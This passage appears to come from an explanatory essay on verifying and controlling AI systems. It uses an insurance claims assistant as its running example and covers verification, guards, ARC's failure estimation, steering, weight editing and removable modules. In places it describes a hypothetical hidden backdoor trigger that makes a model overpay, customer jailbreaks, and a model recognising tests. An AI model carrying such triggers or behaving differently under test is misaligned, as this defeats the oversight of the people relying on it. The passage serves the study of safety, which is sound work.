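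Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The winning rule gives each machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1 and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, where it uses processors and memory in proportion. On the other machine, it would take half of the processors and leave 72 gigabytes of memory that later jobs might be unable to use.

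The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Borg had been using it for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve that May.

Google preferred this rule to a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning. *AlphaEvolve* gives five reasons: the code performed better, and it was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper doesn't report the neural network's results, so readers can't tell how much better the code was. But if it was better at all, Google gave up no performance for readability, and the case supports Rudin's argument.

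Any engineer can read the rule and work out which machine it will choose, but it is less obvious why the choice is good. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with a lot of free capacity, while a common approach to packing is to fill the fullest machines first. The evidence that the rule works comes from the simulator and from measurements after its release. The published code also names *c* "cpu_residual", which suggests the share left over, but *c* is the share used, so a hurried reader could get the rule backwards.

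Predictability comes partly from Borg itself, which checks that a machine can run the job before the rule ranks it. The same check would have limited the damage from a bad neural network.

Ease of deployment is the least convincing reason, because Google has also put a trained model into the same scheduler. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes a model that predicts how long each virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents, will keep running. Engineers compiled the model into Borg's program, and they test and release it like any other code change. It typically produces a prediction in 9 millionths of a second. Google has used an algorithm based on these predictions since early 2024, and it increased the share of empty machines, which Google needs for large jobs and repairs, by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

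Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *LAVA* as a set of boosted decision trees, many small trees whose results are added together. They trained it on about a million examples. They also tried neural networks, but the trees did best. People can read each tree but would struggle to follow the whole collection, and Rudin counts such models among the complex ones. Google therefore seems to use short rules where a few numbers are enough, and larger trained models where the answer depends on many details of a customer's behaviour.

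InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code. The customer has to supply a function that scores each candidate program. An insurer could write one that scores payments, but would find it much harder to write one that scores the politeness of letters.

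### XCON and its thousands of rules

A seven-line rule is an easy case. XCON, which John McDermott began developing in the late 1970s for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, shows what can happen when readable rules multiply. It worked out which cables, cabinets and power supplies each customer's computer order needed. One of its rules was roughly that if the current step was to assign a power supply, the cabinet had space for one and one was available, XCON should put it in the cabinet.

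XCON was a commercial success and ran for years. It had about 750 rules in 1980. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had about 6,200, and that its maintainers expected to change roughly half of them every year as the company's products changed.

Anyone who knew the products could understand a single rule. But all the rules read and changed the same description of the order, so a new rule could affect when any of the others applied. With 750 rules, about 281,000 pairs might interact, and with 6,200, about 19 million. Most pairs never interacted, but no programmer could tell which ones did from reading a rule by itself. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with neurons that they can understand individually.

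The company responded by rewriting XCON with a method called RIME, which made programmers group the rules by task and state the order of the steps explicitly. The method resembles Parnas's advice to divide a program into modules that hide their details from one another. XCON's difficulties are therefore stronger evidence against readable parts without clear boundaries than against readable parts in general. If XCON had been a neural network, its developers would have had to retrain it when the products changed, but they wouldn't have had to find the affected rules by hand.

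### Who reads the code

Readable code protects users only if somebody reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

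The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The total number was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. The way the company reviewed its code changed as well:

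| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that the company wasn't accepting many more changes that obviously failed. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and a hidden trigger or a fault in a rarely used line of code could go unnoticed for years. The records also don't show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had read it carefully, or at all.

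The company had been unusually eager to adopt AI and wasn't trying to build a safer AI system, so other developers might review more carefully. Still, its reviewers faced the problem that constructability would create on a much larger scale. If people can't keep up with the code and AI models review it instead, the developer is relying on black boxes to judge whether the white box is safe. The AI reviewers may be useful, but the developer has to test them from the outside like any other model.

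The amount of code therefore matters as much as its clarity. An insurer can require a named person to read and comment on every change to version B's eligibility rule because the rule is a few lines long, but it couldn't sensibly require this for a million lines of code written to replace the document reader.

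## Proving that a system has a property

Version B's eligibility rule is short enough that a developer can prove things about it as well as read it. Suppose the insurer wants to be sure that the rule never pays more than the policy limit. The rule pays either nothing or the smaller of the hotel bill and the limit. The smaller of the two can't exceed the limit, and neither can a payment of zero if the limit is zero or more, so the rule never pays more than the limit. This proof covers every record the rule could receive, while tests cover only the records tested.

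Verification means proving that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. A program that attempts this, called a verifier, may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input on which the system violates the specification), or run out of time. A proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, unlike the statistical bound from tests that found no failures, so it rules out even a hidden trigger in the stated set.

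### Writing the property down

For a neural network Φ, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general problem as showing that

Φ(*x*) ∉ *S* for every *x* in *X*,

where *X* is the set of inputs, *S* is the set of unsafe outputs, and ∉ means "is not in".

The most common example is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Suppose part of the document reader takes an image *x* of a number on a boarding pass and gives each possible reading *k* a score *f*(*k*, *x*). The highest score wins, and for this image the winner is 14. The network is robust at *x* with radius ε if

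*f*(14, *x*′) > *f*(*k*, *x*′) for every other reading *k* and every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*,

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 1/255 lets every value move by one step. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels then has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants, and a proof covers them all.

This property is still narrow. A real smudge may blacken ten pixels completely, which puts the image outside the stated set. Robustness also doesn't make an answer right, since a network that reads every image as 11 is perfectly robust.

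The insurer would rather prove that its assistant refuses no valid claim:

if valid(*d*), then decision(*d*) = pay, for every set of documents *d*.

valid(*d*) is hard to define. The definition would have to specify which patterns of pixels count as a genuine hotel bill. It would also depend on whether the flight was really late, and the documents may be wrong about that. If a programmer could write valid(*d*) as a working program, the insurer could settle claims with that program and wouldn't need the model. The property is easy to state for version B's rule only because the reader has already turned the documents into hours and pounds.

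### A proof small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let *x*₁ lie between 1 and 1.2 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The specification is that *y* is at least 0.15.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the smallest and largest value of each quantity in turn:

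1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.5, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
2. Neither is ever negative, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ have the same ranges.
3. The smallest possible *y* is 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, and the largest is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

The range from 0 to 0.8 contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the specification because interval arithmetic does not account for *h*₁ and *h*₂ depending on the same *x*₁. For *y* to be 0, both neurons would have to be 1.1, but *h*₁ = 1.1 requires *x*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 1.1 requires *x*₁ = 1.2.

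A verifier gets tighter bounds by tracking such connections. Here *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, so the exact range is 0.2 to 0.6 and the specification holds. Many verifiers do this with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each range from −1 to 1. In this example, *x*₁ = 1.1 + 0.1*a* and *x*₂ = 0.2 + 0.1*b*. The *a* cancels, leaving *y* = 0.4 + 0.2*b*.

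This was easy because neither ReLU ever received a negative number. If *x*₂ can be as high as 1.5, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from −0.5 to 1.1, and *h*₂ follows a different formula on each side of zero. The verifier can split the problem into two cases:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is more than 2.

It can also avoid splitting by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −0.5 and 1.1, ReLU(*z*) is at most 0.6875(*z* + 0.5). Replacing *h*₂ with this line gives a lower bound on *y* that is better than the interval bound but not exact.

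| Method, with *x*₂ up to 1.5 | Lower bound on *y* | Proves that *y* ≥ 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | No |
| Straight line in place of *h*₂ | 0.1375 | No |
| Two cases | 0.2 | Yes |

Splitting gives exact answers, but each neuron whose input may be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limits the size of the networks that such methods can handle. The best verifiers therefore compute quick bounds with straight lines, split a neuron only if the bounds are too loose, and then compute new bounds for each half. This often avoids nearly all the cases, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every network.

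### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, was an early success. It starts by allowing a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, then fixes the inconsistencies one by one. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it often finishes without having to split many neurons into separate cases. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that the verifier could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

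Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Verification took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

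Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The competition had 3,618 problems in total, and the table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on four groups of them.

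| Networks | Weights in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 problems all concerned robustness, and some allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the ones in the competition were hard to verify even though their designers had reduced them to two or three layers. Other problems concerned whether a controller keeps a machine stable, whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical limits, and whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

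The sentence filters are the most similar to a claims assistant. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network classifies those numbers. The proof covers every point in a box that contains the points for the original sentence and a set of its paraphrases. It doesn't cover the language model, so a new paraphrase might fall outside the box.

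Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for a radius of 2/255, classified 83.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66 percent. A network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 percent.

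Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although its developers had built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. No tool found a counterexample to any of these problems, but the benchmark's designers had mostly excluded images with easily found counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could do well on it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

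Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its sums. A property proved with a tiny margin may therefore fail in the deployed network.

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model writes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only send texts to the model and read its answers may have to try every text in the stated set. Verifiers that read the weights can do better, but only for properties far more modest than version A never refusing a valid claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, for inputs close to five examples.

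### Contracts between parts

A modular design lets the developer prove properties of the parts that allow it and then combine the results. Engineers do this with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a part guarantees about its output if its input meets some assumption, which makes the informal argument from parts to whole precise enough to prove. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule for combining two parts:

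1. Part *M*₁ has property *P* whenever assumption *A* is true.
2. Part *M*₂ makes *A* true.
3. Therefore *M*₁ and *M*₂ together have property *P*.

In the paper's main example, a car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. An engineer can prove that the brakes stop the car in time if the camera's network outputs "red". To get a contract for the network, the paper proposes grouping labelled images into clusters and using a verifier to prove that every image within a certain distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label as the centre. The car then provably stops for any red light whose image falls in one of these regions.

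An earlier test of the clustering method on ACAS Xu proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice. The test also found situations in which the network advised a strong right turn when there was no conflict.

The contracts for version B might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
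|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The documents are genuine and legible | The record gives the true delay and bill | Tests |
| Policy finder | The contract database is correct | It returns the customer's threshold and limit | Proof of the search code |
| Eligibility rule | The record, threshold and limit are correct | The payment is what the policy promises | Proof |
| Letter writer | It receives the payment from the rule | The letter states that payment | Tests, or a check on every letter |

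If all the guarantees hold, every customer with genuine, legible documents gets a letter with the right payment. But the only evidence that the document reader meets its guarantee comes from tests, so the conclusion is no more certain than those tests.

Suppose a flight is due to leave at 8:00 on 4 May and leaves at 10:00, two hours late. The reader misreads the scheduled date as 3 May and reports a delay of 26 hours. Under the rule, the insurer then pays £180 that it doesn't owe. The proof about the rule is still valid, because £180 is the right payment for a delay of 26 hours, but its assumption was false. A robustness proof for the reader would help only if this customer's documents were nearly identical to ones that somebody had already labelled.

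### A simple guard for a complicated model

When a developer can't prove that a model keeps to its contract, a guard can check every output. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to machines. A complicated controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A verified monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. The safety proof doesn't rely on any facts about the complicated controller, so that controller can be a neural network.

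*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar device called a safety shield, which a computer generates from a formal specification. Developers can place a shield after the model, where it replaces any unsafe action with a safe one, or before the model, where it removes unsafe actions from the available choices.

Both positions work for version B's letter writer. The insurer can check the sum in each finished letter and send mismatches to a clerk, or it can print the sum in a fixed line and let the model write only the text around it.

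A guard for the document reader can reject impossible records. If the reader had misread the actual departure date as 3 May, the delay would have been minus 22 hours, which is easy to program the guard to reject. A delay of 26 hours is plausible, so the guard can catch that error only by checking another source, such as a database of flight times, which the insurer then has to rely on.

Guards also work for version A. If every payment passes through a program that caps it at the policy limit, the insurer can prove that no payment exceeds the limit, whatever the model writes. It can't use a guard to prevent wrongful refusals, because the guard would have to recognise valid claims itself. The insurer could instead send every refusal to a clerk. If the model refuses 30 percent of 200,000 claims a year, the clerks will have 60,000 to read, and they will also decide some of them wrongly.

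### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the basis for trusting much more powerful systems. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some bound.

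The main argument for this approach is that testing is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Testers can't try every situation, and a capable model may recognise a test. A proof would cover untested situations and wouldn't depend on how the AI behaved during tests. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an AI they don't trust write the proof and use a small, reliable program to check it. This has become more realistic since 2024, as AI models have become far better at mathematics and programming.

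Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, show how such a proof can work for a small system. They write the system as *W*(*S*(*N*)), where *N* is a neural network, *S* is the ordinary software around it and *W* is a model of the world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they choose a simpler property ψ of the network and prove two things:

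ψ(*N*), and, for every *f*, if ψ(*f*) then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*))).

A neural network verifier proves the first, and people prove the second in a proof assistant, a program that checks the proofs they write.

Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position and adjusts its sideways velocity. If both readings are within 3.25 units of the centre, the property ψ requires the adjustment to differ by less than 1.25 from the previous reading minus twice the current one. The researchers proved that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever, as long as the wind never changes by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. They also proved that a medical device with a neural controller is safe.

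The usual objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. If a gust changes the wind by 1.5, or mud on the sensor causes an error of 0.5, the car may leave the road without contradicting the theorem. The model also leaves out ice, burst tyres and other cars. Engineers can allow for stronger winds, but the network may then fail to meet the stricter specification. They can also add a guard that stops the car when the wind exceeds the limit, but the guard has to measure the wind correctly.

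The objection is much more serious for AI with broad tasks. Engineers know the physics of a car or a medical device well enough to choose cautious limits. An AI that advises governments or runs a company affects the world mainly through people, and nobody has a mathematical model that predicts how millions of people will respond. Writing the specification is equally difficult, because "harm" is harder to define than a valid insurance claim. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks promising for controllers and other narrow systems, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a general assistant.

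### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is looking for something between sampling and proof. Its plan, as one of its researchers describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically from the model's structure, even if it has never failed in a test. The plan has four steps:

1. Watch a model's training and record each piece of structure as it forms.
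2. Use this record to improve an estimator, a program that predicts the model's average behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce this estimate.

The "Hotel Miramar-Ostrava" trigger shows how this could help. Suppose version A pays the full limit only when one internal signal detects "Miramar" and another detects "Ostrava". The insurer finds "Miramar" on one in 1,000 hotel bills and "Ostrava" on one in 2,000. If the words occur independently, both appear on about one bill in two million. The insurer could estimate the failure rate this way without seeing a failure, whereas 1,000 test claims would almost certainly include no failures. If fraudsters knew the name, the words would no longer occur independently and the estimate would be far too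 low.

ARC gives the example of estimating whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone who samples 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even and 470 odd would estimate the average score as 60/1,000, or 0.06. If they instead assume that the scores are evenly balanced and unrelated to each other, the 1,000 known scores provide no information about the rest, and the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. This is much closer to the true average, which is very near zero.

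Such an estimate depends on assumptions that may be unproven. Mathematicians had proved that the scores balance, but the essay assumes without proof that the scores are independent. ARC argues that when such an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason, which a researcher could find and add to the estimator.

The centre has had some success with simple networks. One of its algorithms follows the mean, the variance and similar statistics from layer to layer, and estimates a network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. But this result holds on average over networks with random weights, and trained weights are far from random. According to the essay, the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to correct an estimate. They have also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on defining which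 outcomes count as good.

Even complete access to the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, in any practical amount of time, nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid a trigger this well, no practical inspection of them would find it. This is why ARC wants to watch the training itself. An insurer that rents version A has neither the weights nor a record of the training, so it would have to get any such estimate from the model's developer.

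## Changing what a system does

An insurer that has tested its claims assistant, and proved what it can, may still want the assistant to do something different. Control is a developer's ability to change or limit what a system does, with known side effects. It has four measurable qualities:

1. whether a change takes effect, including in cases the developer didn't try
2. what else it alters
3. whether it lasts through later updates and against people who want to reverse it
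4. whether the developer can undo it

### Moving a deadline from 14 to 30 days

Suppose the insurer refuses claims that arrive more than 14 days after the flight, and decides to allow 30. In version B, one line of the eligibility rule compares the claim's age with 14. A programmer changes the number to 30 and tests claims that are 14, 15, 30 and 31 days old. The system should now pay the 15- and 30-day claims, which it used to refuse, and treat the other two as before. She should also search the other parts for the old number, because the letter writer's prompt might still mention a 14-day deadline.

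In version A, the insurer can put the new deadline in the prompt, and the model may apply it at once. But if the insurer has trained the model on old claims, including many refusals of 20-day-old claims, the model may still refuse some. It might also apply other limits less strictly and pay for an eleven-hour delay. By the rule of three, the insurer needs about 300 correctly handled claims between 15 and 30 days old to show that the model gets fewer than 1 percent of them wrong. The insurer then has to rerun all its regression tests to look for side effects.

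| | Version B, one line of code | Version A, new prompt | Version A, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect? | For every correct record | Probably, but only tests can show how often | Probably, but only tests can show how often |
| What else changes? | Nothing, unless another part uses the old deadline | Possibly any letter | Possibly any letter |
| Lasts? | Until someone edits the line | Until someone changes the prompt or the model | Until someone trains or replaces the model |
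| Can the insurer undo it? | Restore the line | Restore the prompt | Reload the old weights |

The example favors version B because a programmer had already put the deadline in a line of its own. No line controls warmth, so if the insurer wanted warmer letters, it would have to change version B's letter writer by the same methods it would use on version A.

### Prompts, training, filters and rollbacks

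Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change what a model does, and the easiest to undo. However, the customer's documents go into the same input as the insurer's instructions, so a customer can add instructions too. A prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules is called a jailbreak. Pope and Belrose, whose essay "AI is easy to control" started the dispute over white boxes, argue that jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* explained that a person carries out the jailbreak, so a person is still in control of the model. This is true, but that person could be a customer trying to defraud the insurer.

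Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The insurer could pair 20-day-old claims with letters that pay them, and gradient descent would make such letters more probable. A cheaper form called LoRA freezes each original table of weights *W* and trains a small addition to it, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are narrow tables. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they contain only 64,000 between them. Deleting the addition restores the original model. The side effects of fine-tuning can be surprising, as with the models that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

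An output filter blocks bad answers without changing the model. The insurer's filter could stop any letter that refuses a 20-day-old claim as late, and send it to a clerk. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters leave a model's underlying abilities intact, so a determined user may still find a way to draw them out.

The insurer can also roll back a change, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. If the insurer rents the model, it can do this only while the provider still offers the old version.

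### Steering a model's activations

Someone with access to a model's internals can also change its activations while it runs, which researchers call steering. Suppose the insurer wants version A to write more apologetic letters. An engineer collects 72 letters that apologise and 72 that don't, runs the model on them, and saves the activations *h* at one layer. She subtracts one average from the other:

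*w* = (average *h* for apologetic letters) − (average *h* for the rest).

Whenever the model writes a letter, the developer replaces *h* at that layer with *h* + α*w*. A larger α should produce more apology, and setting α to zero undoes the change. She can compute *w* with a method called difference-in-means, or take it from a sparse autoencoder if one of its features represents apologies.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each method had to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*a*), following the request (*b*) and writing fluently (*c*). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

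3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer with a good apology that doesn't address the claim would get zero.

| Method | What it changes | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Small added tables of weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | Activations, in a direction trained for steering | 0.543 |
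| Difference-in-means | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.165 |

Prompting, the black-box method, scored higher than the steering methods, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the steering methods improved little or got worse. Increasing α always made the model follow requests less well.

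Methods that are good at detecting a concept in a model's activations aren't always good at controlling it. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was poor at adding one to the model's output. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features that detected the concepts better, they were slightly worse for steering the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the earlier study underrated sparse autoencoders because many of the features had bad labels. They labelled features by checking which were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the 50 best matches from each of the site's forums. For several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in that study.

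Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that some of the improvement came from easier concepts. But features nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept, so the better labels probably helped too. Prompting still had the best overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

Both studies used a model from 2024, and neither tested whether a change lasts when someone tries to reverse it. Prompts are weak against such attempts, so steering might compare better with prompting in a test with hostile users.

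### Editing a fact in the weights

Weight editing makes a lasting change without retraining the whole model. The best-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a table of weights *W* as a memory. When the model reads "Autonomous University of Madrid", the layer receives a list of activations *k*, the key, and returns *Wk*, which helps to produce the answer "Spain". To make the model answer "Sweden", ROME calculates an output *v* that leads to "Sweden" and changes *W* so that it returns *v* for this key. The simplest such change is

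*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The output stays the same for inputs at right angles to *k*, but changes somewhat for inputs that resemble *k*. ROME reduces this side effect by using statistics on the keys of many other subjects.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. Patching the original activations back in, a few layers at a time, shows which layers restore the prediction "Seattle" and so seem to carry the fact.

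It seems obvious that an engineer should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the possible rise:

(*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before).

Other scores covered rewordings of the prompt and side effects on similar subjects, such as whether an edit about Paris also moved Marseille.

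Causal tracing was almost useless for predicting which edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME edits, but the edits still worked.

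One reason may be that ROME left few failures for tracing to predict, since it achieved more than 96 percent of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

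They still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information, and they tested only short factual sentences on old models. But their result suggests that understanding how a model works may not show a developer how to control it. In version B, the line that contains the deadline is also the line to change. In version A, an engineer might find the layer where the model compares the claim's age with 14 days and still do better by editing a different layer. An edit that changes the deadline in the model's answers to 30 days might also fail to change how it decides a 20-day-old claim.

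### Training parts that can be removed

A developer can avoid the search by deciding in advance where a network will store something. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training data can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version. To train a model whose knowledge of biology can be removed, a developer reserves some of the weights for biology and then follows these rules:

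- On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- On text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Leaving biology out of the training data is simpler than gradient routing but works badly if the labels are incomplete. With gradient routing, unlabelled biology text tends to change the weights reserved for biology most, because they already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested their method on a small model trained on Wikipedia, and the model needed about 6 percent more computation to learn general knowledge.

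They then trained the model on biology text to restore the knowledge. It needed 92 million word pieces to catch up with an ordinary model, about as many as a model that had never seen the subject. A model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training, with a method called RMU, needed only 13 million. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that such training mostly hides knowledge.

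Roland and colleagues built models of up to 5 billion weights with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A layer's output is the sum

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*),

where *E*₁ is the main part, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 or 0. The four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run. A vaccine laboratory could get the version with virology and the public the one without. Setting a switch between 0 and 1 restores part of the ability, and moving it doesn't affect general performance.

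The last two qualities of control often conflict, because a change that is easy to undo may not last. Removable modules largely avoid this conflict. The developer can undo the removal by switching the module back on, while a user without the module has to teach the model the subject again.

Roland and colleagues caution that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. They also don't know whether the results hold for the largest models, or whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant would blur the separation.

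Both methods have to start before the model learns the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished models. Their method, REX, works on models that contain many small networks called experts, with a router that sends each word piece to a few of them. It has four main steps:

1. Find the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them, and weaken the originals.
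2. Train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text can't use them.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

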